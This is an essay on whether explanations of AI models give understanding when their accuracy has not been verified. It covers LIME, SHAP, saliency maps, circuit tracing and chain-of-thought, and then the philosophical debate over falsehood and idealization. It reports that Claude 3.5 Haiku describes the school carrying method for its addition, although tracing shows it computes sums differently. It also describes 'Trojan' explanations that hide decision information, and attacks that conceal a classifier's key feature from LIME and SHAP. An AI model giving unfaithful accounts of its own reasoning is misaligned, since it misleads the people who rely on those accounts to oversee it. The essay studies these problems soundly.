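# Whether explanations of AI models give understanding when their accuracy has not been verified

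## Explanations, accuracy and understanding

An explanation of an AI model is an account, produced by an interpretability or model-explanation method, of why the model behaved as it did. People want such accounts because a training procedure, rather than an engineer, determines how a neural network labels a photograph or answers a question. The procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good, and engineers can inspect every number without being able to say in ordinary terms what the network does with them. Researchers have developed many methods for explaining what the network does. The resulting explanations are often easy to read, but often nobody has checked whether they describe the model accurately.

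Suppose a user asks Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answers 95. When the user asks how it got there, the model describes the method taught at school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The sum is right and the method is sound, so the user has no obvious reason to look further. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the computation inside the model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* and found two parallel pathways, neither of which is the school method. One estimates the total at about 92. The other works out only that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5, and the two results together give 95.

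The user gained at least a correct recipe for adding from the reply, along with a false belief about the model. Whether that amounts to understanding, and of what, is a separate question. Another is whether to prefer the traced account or the model's own. Both explain how this model reached 95 at the same level of detail, but they cannot both be true, so somebody who has both needs a reason to choose one. Most users have only one and never learn that another was available.

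### How the explanations are made

A surrogate model is a simpler model fitted to imitate a complex one and read as an explanation of it. The best-known recipe is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Suppose a classifier $f$ sorts documents by topic. LIME generates thousands of altered copies of one document by deleting words at random, runs every copy through $f$, and fits a small linear model $g$ to the outputs, with more weight on copies that stay close to the original. Formally, the explanation of input $x$ is

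$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x) = \sum_{z,z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

$G$ is the family of permitted simple models, $z$ is an altered copy of $x$, and $z'$ is a row of ones and zeros showing which words remain in that copy. The weight $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ from the original grows. $\Omega(g)$ penalises complexity; for text, it limits the explanation to $K$ words. The user sees those words with their weights. The surrogate has to match $f$ only near $x$, but if $f$ bends sharply there, no linear model will fit even that region. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore suggest showing users an estimate of the fit along with the explanation.

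SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The players are the model's $M$ input features, together forming the set $F$, and the payoff is the output. Let $v(S)$ be the output one would expect knowing only the features in $S$, that is $v(S) = E[f(z) \mid z_S]$. Feature $i$ then receives

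$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds to the expected output once the features in $S$ are known, and the fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly those features come before $i$. For example, suppose a credit model uses only income and debt, and its expected output is 0.2 when neither is known, 0.5 when only income is known, 0.3 when only debt is known and 0.8 when both are known. Income adds 0.3 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, so it receives the average, 0.4. Debt adds 0.1 if it comes first and 0.3 if it comes second, so it receives 0.2. Together these add up to the whole rise from 0.2 to 0.8.

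Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that add up feature contributions in this way, only the Shapley values have three properties: the contributions and the baseline sum to the output; a missing feature contributes zero; and a feature's contribution never falls when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs. The theorem starts from a given $v$, so it does not prove that SHAP gives the right explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) stresses that the theorem leaves the choice of $v$ open and that the choice has consequences. In practice, the computed values can also differ from the exact ones, because exact values take so much computation that software samples instead, and commonly assumes that features are statistically independent even when, like income and debt, they are related.

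Saliency maps take less computation, needing only one backward pass through the network. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) takes the score $S_c(I)$ that an image classifier gives to class $c$ for image $I$ and computes its derivative with respect to every pixel, $w = \partial S_c / \partial I$, at that image. The map shows the largest absolute value of $w$ across the colour channels at each pixel. A bright pixel is one where a tiny change would move the score a lot. A reader who takes the bright region to be "what the network looked at" is inferring more than the map shows, because it measures only the effect of tiny changes.

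A circuit is a part of a network said to be responsible for a given behaviour. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the technique behind the addition finding. Researchers train a more readable "replacement model" to approximate parts of the original. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the replacement contained 30 million features, units that often respond to a recognisable concept such as "Texas" or "ends in 5". For each prompt, software draws a graph of how features influenced one another and the output, then removes the weak links. Researchers label the remaining features and group them by hand. Because the graph describes the replacement, Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses about the original. They report that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

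A language model may state its reasoning before its answer, in step-by-step text called a chain of thought, or afterwards, when a user asks why. The model writes an after-the-fact explanation by the same word-by-word prediction that produced the answer. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that it does this without access to a record of how it produced the answer. Lindsey and colleagues similarly argue that the model in the addition case learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do sums separately. A chain of thought is a better candidate for an accurate explanation, because the model computes its answer from a context that includes it. However, *State over Tokens* (2025) emphasises that the text may set out a valid path to the solution without being the computation that the model performed.

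The newest kind of explanation puts a model's activations into words. An activation is the list of numbers that a layer of the network produces while processing an input. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which one language model turns an activation into a paragraph and another turns the paragraph back into numbers. Training rewards the pair for getting close to the original numbers, but does not directly reward paragraphs for being true or even readable. Some of the paragraphs contain confabulations, which are fluent statements that nothing in the model or its input supports. Another design, the activation oracle, learns from questions about activations whose answers researchers already know, which limits it to topics where such answers exist.

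### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, did much to distinguish two terms that recur in this literature. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Explaining addition by the carried 1 is highly plausible but unfaithful, which does little harm in arithmetic. Jacovi and Goldberg ask the reader to picture a judge who sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case, since the judge relies on it in a decision with legal consequences.

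An unfaithful explanation can still help users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for a model's answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers when punctuation is highlighted, and they make better decisions. The highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers, so an improvement in users' decisions does not show that the explanations are faithful.

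Faithfulness has a weaker and a stronger sense. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer, over some range of inputs. The school method for 36 + 59 yields the same output as the model, so only checking the intermediate steps shows that the model works differently. Faithfulness in the stronger sense comes in degrees, because every explanation short of the full model leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg think the sensible target is an explanation that is faithful enough for its purpose, on the models and inputs at hand.

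Even a careful reader usually cannot tell whether an explanation is accurate. Judging whether it matches the model requires knowing what the model does, and a reader who knew that would not need the explanation. Readers can judge only whether the reasons given look like good ones, that is, whether the explanation is plausible.

Experiments on chains of thought support this. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured how much each step mattered by restarting the model from that point 50 times and counting how often it reached its original final answer. In one geometry problem, two steps read almost alike, both saying roughly "maybe I made an error". The earlier one had no effect, but the later one uncovered a wrong sign in a coordinate and raised the chance of the original final answer from about 52% to about 94%. Language models asked to identify the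 important steps from the text alone beat a simple baseline but scored well below the limit set by noise in the measurements. Special training helped a good deal when the final answer was wrong but much less when it was right. Human readers did even worse on a related task. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) asked people which steps in a reasoning text had causally influenced later ones. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

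Stated reasons can still be useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that when other language models had to predict how a model would behave, showing them the model's self-explanations corrected roughly a third of their wrong predictions in the best cases. This is decent evidence that such explanations carry information about the model on average. But finding this out took an experiment with a baseline, and a reader cannot tell from the wording of a single explanation whether it is one of the helpful ones.

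A common experimental test deletes the words that an explanation cites and checks whether the output changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues object that a language model may keep its answer by using background knowledge, or change it because a comma is missing, so either result can be hard to interpret. Different tests also rest on different assumptions and can give different results. For this reason, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

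### What there is to understand

A person who says "the explanation helped me understand" might have understood the content of the explanation, the model, or the part of the world that the model is about.

An explanation can be accurate about a model without teaching anything about the subject the model was trained on. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs of wolves and huskies, in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to label snowy pictures "wolf". When it mislabelled a husky as a wolf, a LIME explanation of the mistake highlighted the snow. A reader of that explanation learns something true about the classifier but nothing about wolves. The user in the addition example, by contrast, learned something true about arithmetic but something false about the model. Lundberg and Lee list insight into "the process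 being modeled" among the benefits of interpreting a model correctly. Such insight requires both that the explanation is faithful to the model and that the model has picked up something real about the process, and either condition can hold without the other.

An explanation can give readers a wrong idea of how a model reaches its decisions even when it is faithful by the usual standard. Some text classifiers have two stages, a selector that highlights a few words and a predictor that sees only those words, so the highlights look faithful by construction. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, point out that the selector could determine the class itself and encode it in the positions of the highlights, for example by highlighting the start of the text for one class and the end for another. They call the result a Trojan explanation.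 To test whether this could happen, they trained another network on the pattern of highlighted positions, without the words. For one system that classified film reviews, this network recovered about 69% of the decisions, against 50% for guessing. The positions therefore carried information about the decisions, though this does not prove that the predictor used it. A reader who knows which words are highlighted and assumes that the predictor relied on their meaning may be wrong about the model.

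People also need understanding at different scales. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, use the example of a system that ranks job applicants. April, a rejected applicant, wants to know why, and so needs understanding-why, a grasp of the reason for one output. Sam, an auditor who has to judge whether the system is fair overall and will stay so, needs something closer to what philosophers call objectual understanding, a grasp of a whole subject or system and how its parts fit together.

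Most of the methods above help April more than Sam. LIME, SHAP values, saliency maps and circuit graphs each start from a single input, and a feature that matters near one input may be irrelevant elsewhere. Ribeiro and colleagues make a similar distinction between trusting a prediction and trusting a model. To help users decide whether to trust a model, they propose showing a varied set of explanations, chosen to cover the features that matter across many inputs. These explanations are a sample, so how much they reveal about the whole model depends on how consistently it behaves between the cases shown.

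### Felt and tested understanding

Philosophers disagree about what understanding is, and an experimenter cannot wait for them to finish. The proposal of Speith and colleagues is to identify it, for work on AI explanations, by what a person can do. They describe six groups of abilities, roughly in order of difficulty, and the hiring system illustrates most of them:

- *Recognizing*: the hiring manager can see that an output means April came tenth.
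- *Assessing*: April can judge whether her rejection was unreasonable or rested on a protected attribute.
- *Predicting*: a careers consultant can anticipate how the system will rank her at another company.
- *Intervening*: April can change her application so as to rise in the ranking, or a developer can change the system itself.
- *Explaining*: someone can describe which causes or components produced the ranking, and how.
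- *Designing*: a developer can specify a system of this kind, component by component, so that it meets set requirements. Training an opaque network that happens to work does not count.

A person might be able to explain how a system reached an output but lack the medical or legal knowledge to assess whether the output was appropriate.

Felt understanding, a person's own sense or report that they understand, differs from tested understanding, which is what the person can do with the explanation. Speith and colleagues want to exclude self-reports from measurements of understanding, because a report cannot distinguish the sense of understanding from the ability. They cite work by the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil, who asked people to explain everyday objects and found them systematically overconfident about how well they could. Ribeiro's team tested understanding in the husky study by showing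 27 graduate students ten of the classifier's predictions and asking how they thought it told the animals apart. Twelve mentioned snow as a possible feature before seeing the explanations, and 25 did afterwards. The researchers could mark the answers because they had deliberately trained the classifier to rely on snow, whereas users of ordinary models don't have a known answer to check against.

One objection to the abilities view is that someone might parrot an explanation without grasping it, or predict correctly by luck. Speith and colleagues reply that parroting does not count as explaining, nor guessing as predicting, and that a good test will detect both, for instance by requiring a reformulation or predictions across a range of altered cases. They concede that on a more demanding account of understanding, abilities are only fallible proxies for it. This concession seems right, though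 it leaves a harder case than parroting. Users of the punctuation-highlighting system can assess the model's answers better than before, reliably and not by luck, but they would fail if asked to predict what deleting a highlighted word would do. On the abilities view, they understand the system in one respect and not in another. A defender of factivity, the thesis that one understands something only if one's beliefs about it, or at least the central ones, are true, would say that they do not understand it.

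### False, unchecked and verified explanations

An explanation is false if it misdescribes how the model works, and unchecked if nobody has compared it with what the model does. The reply about carrying the 1 was false from the start, and it was also unchecked until somebody traced the computation. If the model had carried the 1, the same reply would have been true but equally unchecked, and the user could not have told the difference from reading it.

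An explanation is verified when it has passed a test it would probably have failed if it were false. When Claude 3.5 Haiku is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answers "Austin", and Lindsey and colleagues' circuit graph suggested that it does so partly through an internal step representing Texas. To test this, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, which they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The output changed to "Sacramento", which would be hard to explain if the model had no such step. The account of addition has similar support. When the model was completing a citation whose year ended in 5, replacing the features for "6 plus 9" with those for "9 plus 9" changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998.

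Not every experiment on a model is a test in this sense. Lindsey and colleagues note that their interventions guarantee that some measured effects inside the network will agree with the graph, so they put most weight on changes in the model's output. A method's general record is also weaker evidence than a test of the particular explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues found that LIME recovered over 90% of the features that mattered in simple classifiers that used at most ten features for any input. This is a reason to take LIME seriously, but it does not verify the explanations LIME produces for a large network.

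Failing to verify an explanation also differs from refuting it. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* considers an activation description about dogs when the model was reading a baking recipe. The description is unlikely to be a true account of the computation, but it could be, so the post does not call it false. A single description can contain both refuted and unverified claims. A reader can refute a false claim that the input mentions a king by reading the input, but has no text against which to check a claim that the model suspects it is being tested.

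## Philosophical arguments on whether inaccurate explanations can give understanding

A false statement can help someone understand a subject better. Teachers tell children that humans descended from apes, and physics students learn a gas law that no real gas obeys exactly. If falsehoods help people understand evolution and gases, an unfaithful explanation might help someone understand an AI model. Philosophers debated whether falsehoods can give understanding, mostly using examples from science, and writers on AI later adopted their positions.

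### How much has to be true

Strict factivists hold that understanding consists only of true beliefs. On the strictest reading, every belief a person has about the subject must be true. Carter and Gordon (2016), in *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief*, object that understanding would then be very rare, because an expert with one false belief about a minor corner of her field would not understand the field. They find the opposite extreme, that truth is irrelevant, even worse, because an internally consistent delusion would then count as understanding. It would also make no sense to stop crediting someone with understanding quantum mechanics after discovering that all the books he learned it from were full of false information, yet we would do so.

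Carter and Gordon settle on a moderate view, which they credit to the philosopher Jonathan Kvanvig, that someone can understand a subject despite false peripheral beliefs, as long as their central beliefs about it are true. On this view, a developer who knows that the husky classifier relies on snow, but is wrong about exactly how much, still understands the classifier. A user who thinks that Claude adds by carrying the 1 does not understand how it adds, because that false belief is central. They admit that a full theory needs a principled way to separate central beliefs from peripheral ones, but they do not offer one. This matters for neural networks, where hundreds of small influences may together outweigh the three features at the top of a list.

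The philosopher Catherine Elgin rejects the moderate view as well. *The Truth About Better Understanding?* (Ross, 2021) presents her as holding that falsehoods can be central to an understanding if they are "true enough" for the purpose. One of her arguments concerns idealizations, which are deliberate falsehoods in a scientific model that help people grasp what the model is about. The ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas, but it holds exactly only for molecules that take up no space and do not attract one another, and no real gas has such molecules. Physicists still keep the law central to thermodynamics and do not see its idealization as a reason to replace it.

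Her other argument is that people can improve their understanding by learning false theories. An eight-year-old who believes that humans descended from apes is wrong, since humans and the other great apes share an ancestor that was not strictly an ape. But the child is much closer to understanding evolution than one who believes that humans came from butterflies. Astronomers' understanding likewise improved with each false theory, from Copernicus's circular orbits to Kepler's ellipses to Newton's theory.

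Ross thinks that not all of these falsehoods can be defended as approximately true. Astronomers who believed that the Sun circled a stationary Earth understood the cosmos better than people who thought that gods pushed the planets around, yet their belief was not even approximately true. Biologists use models with infinitely large populations, and it is unclear what it would mean for a finite population to be approximately infinite.

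### Getting true beliefs from false statements

Ross defends a milder form of strict factivity, on which false beliefs can coexist with understanding but never add to it. He imagines a man from Espoo, a city next to Helsinki, who tells a bartender in London that he is from Helsinki. The bartender has probably never heard of Espoo, so the false answer gives him more true beliefs than the true one would, such as that the man is Finnish and is used to cold winters. Likewise, a child who hears that humans descended from apes usually also comes to believe that humans have non-human ancestors, have a lot in common with apes, and became what they are through gradual change.

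Two comparisons support his claim that the understanding comes entirely from the true beliefs. In the first, two children both falsely believe that humans descended from apes, but one thinks the change was gradual and the other thinks it happened overnight. The child who thinks it was gradual understands evolution better. In the second, two children already have all the true beliefs, and only one is told that humans descended from apes. If she infers nothing further that is true, it is hard to see why she would understand evolution better than the other child.

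Ross treats scientific models the same way. Crows on Mandarte Island in British Columbia open whelks by dropping them onto rocks from about 5 metres. A biologist, Zach, built a model showing that this height strikes a good balance between the energy a crow spends on flying and the chance that the shell breaks. The model assumes that all flight is horizontal and that every crow uses energy at the same rate. Ross argues that a casual reader who notices neither assumption still learns why the crows choose that height, because learning this doesn't require believing that crows fly only horizontally.

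This seems right about the crows, and it explains why failing to notice an idealization can be harmless. But it helps a great deal if someone who knew the relevant facts chose the falsehood well. The stranger knows where he comes from, a good teacher knows roughly what the truth is, and Zach had watched what the crows do. The software that generates an explanation of a neural network has no such knowledge. A user who hears that Claude carries the 1 can infer some truths about arithmetic, but it is hard to name anything new that the user could infer about the model.

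Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, ask what the false part of an idealization contributes. Their main example is a derivation of the ideal gas law from statistical mechanics. It starts from a sum over all the states that the gas could be in,

$$Z = \sum e^{-E/kT},$$

where $E$ is the energy of a state, $T$ the temperature and $k$ Boltzmann's constant. Now assume, falsely, that the $N$ particles do not interact. The range of states open to each particle is then proportional to the volume $V$, so $Z = V^N f(T)^N$ for some function $f$ of the temperature. The logarithm of $Z$ contains the term $N \ln V$, whose derivative is $N/V$, and this gives the law:

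$$PV = VkT\,\frac{d \ln Z}{dV} = NkT.$$

Without the false assumption, the same theory gives a longer equation, the virial equation:

$$\frac{PV}{NkT} = 1 + \frac{B}{V} + \frac{C}{V^2} + \frac{D}{V^3} + \dots$$

$B$ corrects for interactions between pairs of molecules, $C$ for interactions among triplets, and so on. When the gas is thin, $V$ is large, so the corrections shrink towards zero and the equation reduces to the ideal gas law.

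Sullivan and Khalifa conclude that the false assumption made the calculation easier and the irrelevance of the interactions more obvious, but that the longer derivation gives the same knowledge with more effort. The assumption was also safe only because the corrections vanish. If the corrections had stayed large, setting the interactions to zero would have made the interactions seem irrelevant when they were not. The false assumption is therefore convenient, but any understanding comes from the parts that are approximately true.

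They reason in the same way about Schelling's model of segregation, in which agents on a grid move whenever fewer than 30% of their neighbours are of their own type, and the grid ends up segregated. The model ignores racist laws and whether people can afford to move. Later researchers used survey data on people's real preferences and still found that preferences can contribute to segregation. If these researchers had found that no real city became segregated in this way, nobody would have a reason to think that Schelling had identified a cause of segregation.

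A defender of idealization can reply that people with ordinary brains need convenience to understand anything. Sullivan and Khalifa respond by separating legibility, which is how easily people can follow a model, from understanding what the model is about, since many crackpot models are legible. Sullivan and Khalifa claim only that the examples so far do not show that falsehoods as such contribute to understanding, so the burden of proof lies with those who think they do. The distinction between legibility and understanding is useful for AI even if that claim is wrong, because a short list of weighted words is legible whether or not it is faithful to the AI model it is meant to explain.

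### Afactivism

Taylor (2023), in *Afactivism about understanding cognition*, thinks that in cognitive science nobody can yet settle the dispute about truth, and that philosophers should therefore stop tying understanding to truth there. He writes $T(p)$ for "explanation $p$ is true", $A(p)$ for "people accept $p$", and $U(x,p)$ for "$p$ gives understanding of $x$". The main positions are then:

- strict factivism, on which true explanations and only those give understanding: $\forall p\,\exists x\,\bigl(T(p) \leftrightarrow U(x,p)\bigr)$
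- non-factivism, on which some false explanations give understanding: $\exists p\,\exists x\,\bigl(\neg T(p) \wedge U(x,p)\bigr)$
- afactivism, on which acceptance decides the matter and truth is irrelevant: $\forall p\,\exists x\,\bigl(A(p) \leftrightarrow U(x,p)\bigr)$

Accepting an explanation, for Taylor, means committing oneself to using it in further research, which a person can do without believing it.

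His argument starts from a disagreement among philosophers about mental representations, which cognitive scientists constantly use to explain behaviour. Some philosophers take these representations to be real, while others regard them as part of an idealized model. People who disagree about which parts of an explanation are idealized cannot agree on which of the beliefs they draw from it are true. This is a problem for Ross because, on Ross's account, experts who disagreed about whether "all crow flight is horizontal" was an idealization could not say what a reader of Zach's model had understood. It is also a problem for Elgin's position, which needs examples of explanations that people agree are false.

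A strict factivist can accept all of this without giving up factivism. Two people may disagree about which witness knows what happened without concluding that knowing has nothing to do with truth. The sham books are a problem for Taylor's afactivism too, because under it a research community that accepted a false theory and found it useful would count as understanding its subject. Taylor offers the view only provisionally and only for cognitive science, and he says that it would lose its support if researchers came to agree on what is idealized. Such agreement should be easier to reach about AI models than about people, because researchers can experiment on models more freely. Anyone with full access to a network can change its inputs or internal activations and watch the result, as Lindsey's team did with the Texas features.

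### Rudin's objection and Páez's answer

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of black-box models, whose workings are too complex for people to follow, "must be wrong". Her reasoning, which Páez quotes in *Axe the X in XAI*, is that an explanation completely faithful to what the model computes would equal the model, and people could use the explanation instead. An explanation simpler than the model must therefore differ from it somewhere. Rudin advises people to stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions.

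Rudin's argument works well against surrogate models that people read as copies of the original. It does not cover every explanation, because an explanation can be partial without being false. A counterfactual explanation, for example, tells a user what change to the input would have changed the output. "With 5,000 more in income, you would have got the loan" is true if someone ran the model on that input and it approved the loan. The argument also does not establish how wrong a surrogate is, or on which inputs. An error on inputs that nobody will submit matters less than an error about an applicant the bank is about to refuse.

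Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, argues that researchers should aim for understanding and give up on explanations in the traditional scientific sense. He gives three reasons. First, a scientific explanation has to be true, and he thinks nobody has enough access to a deep network's workings to give one, whereas models and idealizations can give understanding while being literally false. Second, understanding depends on the audience, since a doctor or parole officer is not expected to acquire a computer scientist's expertise, and AI researchers often build explanations for themselves. Third, trust depends on people's goals and aversion to risk as well as on what they know. Only the first reason concerns truth. The other two are good reasons to design explanations around their readers, but they would be just as good if every explanation had to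 be true.

Páez notes in a footnote that philosophers often relax factivity for objectual understanding, the grasp of a whole subject, but that relaxing it remains controversial for understanding why something happened. The philosophical support for understanding through inaccurate explanations is therefore weakest for questions like that of April, the rejected job applicant, who wants to understand why the system rejected her.

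In the later chapter, Páez argues that a deep network's outputs have no explanation that people could know to be true. He is responding to philosophers who proposed explaining an output by listing the input and every weight in the network, then deducing the result. He fairly objects that such an explanation, even if true, would not reveal how the input features relate to the output, because the effect of each feature depends on all the others. He also objects that nobody can verify which weights the network has, since many different settings would fit the training data equally well. But the weights are stored in a file after training, and anyone who has the file can read them, even if the training data do not determine them. The hard part is finding a true description that is short enough to grasp, and the Texas experiment suggests that researchers can sometimes confirm parts of one.

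Páez's chapter replaces the truth condition for understanding with success in use. On this account, a person understands a model if she can use what she has learned about it, above all to work out what the model would do if things were different. The surrogate only has to be "true enough", in Elgin's phrase. Páez prefers surrogates for the whole model, such as short decision trees, to local methods like LIME, because a reader can follow the other branches of a tree and see what would have happened. One of his examples, a list of if-then rules for stroke risk, fits the argument poorly because it makes the predictions itself and has no black box to misdescribe. Rudin and its other designers built it from patient data, and it is the kind of readable model she wants people to use instead of a black box.

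Truth still matters if understanding is judged by success in use. Páez doubts that understanding can be factive, partly because many claims about what would have happened under other conditions cannot be verified. With an AI model, researchers can usually verify such claims by changing the input and running the model again. If understanding means getting these cases right, a surrogate's errors count against it wherever the user relies on it, and researchers can measure whether it is "true enough".

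### Surrogate models as idealizations

Some critics call surrogate explanations mere rationalizations. They argue that a surrogate probably does not give much understanding because it computes a different function from the model and sometimes gives different outputs. The philosopher Will Fleisher accepts that LIME's surrogates have both defects, but he denies that this rules out understanding, because people learn from idealized scientific models that have the same defects. Sullivan (2024) takes up his argument in *SIDEs*.

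Fleisher thinks LIME has three qualities of a good idealization. Its linear model is simple enough to follow. It gives most features a weight of zero to show that they make no difference, much as physicists set molecular interactions to zero. It also focuses on one of the network's many causal patterns, the one connecting recognisable input features with the decision being explained.

This reply to the general charge succeeds. An explanation can still give understanding if its inner workings differ from the model's or if it occasionally gives a wrong output. Whether a particular explanation does so depends on whether the features it flags as irrelevant really are irrelevant, and a small example shows how they can turn out to be relevant.

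Take a model with a single input, $f(x) = x^2$, and ask for an explanation at $x = 0$. Fit a straight line to the model's outputs at points spread symmetrically around zero, using weights that are also symmetric. The average of $x$ is then zero, and the slope of the best-fitting line is

$$b = \frac{E[x \cdot x^2]}{E[x^2]} = \frac{E[x^3]}{E[x^2]} = 0,$$

because every positive $x^3$ cancels against a negative one. This holds however wide the neighbourhood is. The surrogate therefore gives $x$ a weight of zero, and a reader will naturally conclude that $x$ does not matter. But moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 4.

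The zero weight correctly describes the model's behaviour very close to $x = 0$, where the curve is flat and moving to 0.1 raises the output by only 0.01. But the reader falsely concludes that the model ignores $x$. A model that did ignore $x$ would get the same zero weight, so readers cannot tell the two models apart from the weight alone. Explanations can also mislead where the curve is not flat. At $x = 1$, a symmetric neighbourhood gives a slope of 2, which suggests that moving to $x = -1$ would lower the output by 4, but the output at both points is 1.

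The LIME surrogate and the ideal gas law both leave out terms that are small in one region and large in another. The ideal gas law keeps the leading term of the virial equation and drops $B/V$ and everything after it. In a small neighbourhood, the surrogate keeps the constant and linear terms of $f(x) = 0 + 0 \cdot x + x^2$ and drops the last one. Physicists know about the terms they dropped. If $B/V$ is 0.001 and the later terms are negligible, the true pressure is 0.1% above the figure from the ideal law; if $B/V$ is 0.2, it is 20% above. They also know that these corrections grow as the gas gets denser, and at high pressure they switch to another equation, such as van der Waals's. A LIME user sees a weight of zero, which gives no information about the missing $x^2$ term.

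Ribeiro and colleagues suggested showing users an estimate of the fit. This might serve as a warning, but that depends on how fit is measured. For points spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the line looks excellent by its average squared error, which is about 0.000009, but terrible by the share of the variation in the output that it accounts for, which is zero.

Ross's defence of the unwitting reader also does not extend to this example. A reader who misses the idealizations in the crow model still gains true beliefs about crows, whereas the main belief a reader would form about the model here is false if they miss the idealization. A moderate factivist would have to call that belief central, since the model has only one feature. Elgin could say that the surrogate is true enough for a user who will stay very close to zero, but the user would need to know about that condition.

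### Sullivan's framework

In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM had a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. The institute later removed this simplification because it put too much of the blame on farms. The ideal gas law contains falsehoods too, so Sullivan argues that falsehood alone cannot be what was wrong with the nitrogen model. Her framework, SIDEs, is a series of questions for separating successful idealizations from deceptive explanations:

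1. *Purpose*: what is the explanation for in this setting, and what should it be for? A user may want to understand the model, to contest a decision, or to find out how to get a better one.
2. *Idealization practice*: which established way of simplifying does the method follow, and what justifies it for this purpose? Sullivan assumes, as Fleisher does, that most methods aim at minimalist idealization, which keeps the factors that make a difference and distorts only those that do not.
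3. *Ideals and rules*: which values govern the practice, and what test would show that a method lives up to them? For minimalist idealization the values are simplicity and the isolation of difference-makers.
4. *User-facing explanation*: does the version that users see fit the purpose, and do users realise that it is limited?

An idealization succeeds if it meets the standard at every step and the steps fit together. A method that passes a mathematical test can still fail at the last step, for example if a company picks only the explanations its customers will find agreeable.

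For the third step, Sullivan proposes three possible rules. Let $b$ be the black box, $e$ the explanation model, $X$ the full set of input features and $I_e$ the set of features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. Then

$$\text{map: } \forall x\; b(x) = e(x), \qquad \text{elimination: } \forall Y \subset I_e\; b(X - Y) = b(X), \qquad \text{prob: } \forall x\; P(\text{rule}(x)) > t.$$

Map requires the explanation model to give the same output as the black box for every input. Elimination requires that removing any of the supposedly irrelevant features leaves the decision unchanged. Prob relaxes either condition, requiring it to hold only with a probability above some threshold $t$.

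She finds that LIME and SHAP fail. On map, she cites a comparison in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box and LIME often scored lower. She knows of no experiment that tests elimination, but infers that the methods do not reliably satisfy it. Her reasons are that other researchers have hidden a classifier's most important feature from both LIME and SHAP, and that small changes to an input can change the explanation a lot. Prob gives a better result if the threshold is low enough. That may be enough for an engineer looking for bugs, but the most probable reason for a decision may be of little use to a person who wants the actual one.

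The failure on map is a weak objection, because the ideal gas law would fail too, since it gives wrong pressures for dense gases. A surrogate that passed on every input would be the redundant copy in Rudin's argument. Elimination is closer to what users need, but the evidence on it is indirect. Deliberate attacks show that a method can miss the main feature, but not how often this happens with ordinary models. Whether a surrogate passes also depends on what removing a feature means. In the example of $x^2$ at $x = 0$, the surrogate passes if removing $x$ means setting it to 0, because the output does not change, but fails if it means substituting some other value, such as 2. Sullivan presents her analysis as qualitative, and it depends on the working assumption that these methods aim at minimalist idealization.

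The main problem with counterfactual explanations is that they can be meant to give understanding or to help someone get a different outcome, and these purposes can require different explanations. Suppose that an applicant's race was the biggest factor in a refused loan. An explanation meant to give understanding should mention race, but one meant to help the applicant succeed next time has to leave it out, because nobody can change their race. It will suggest something like paying off a debt instead. An applicant who concludes that the debt was the reason for the refusal will misunderstand the model, even though the advice may be correct. Good advice has to fit the world as well as the model, so a method needs some account of how changing one feature, such as income, affects others. Sullivan reports that most of these methods do not attempt one.

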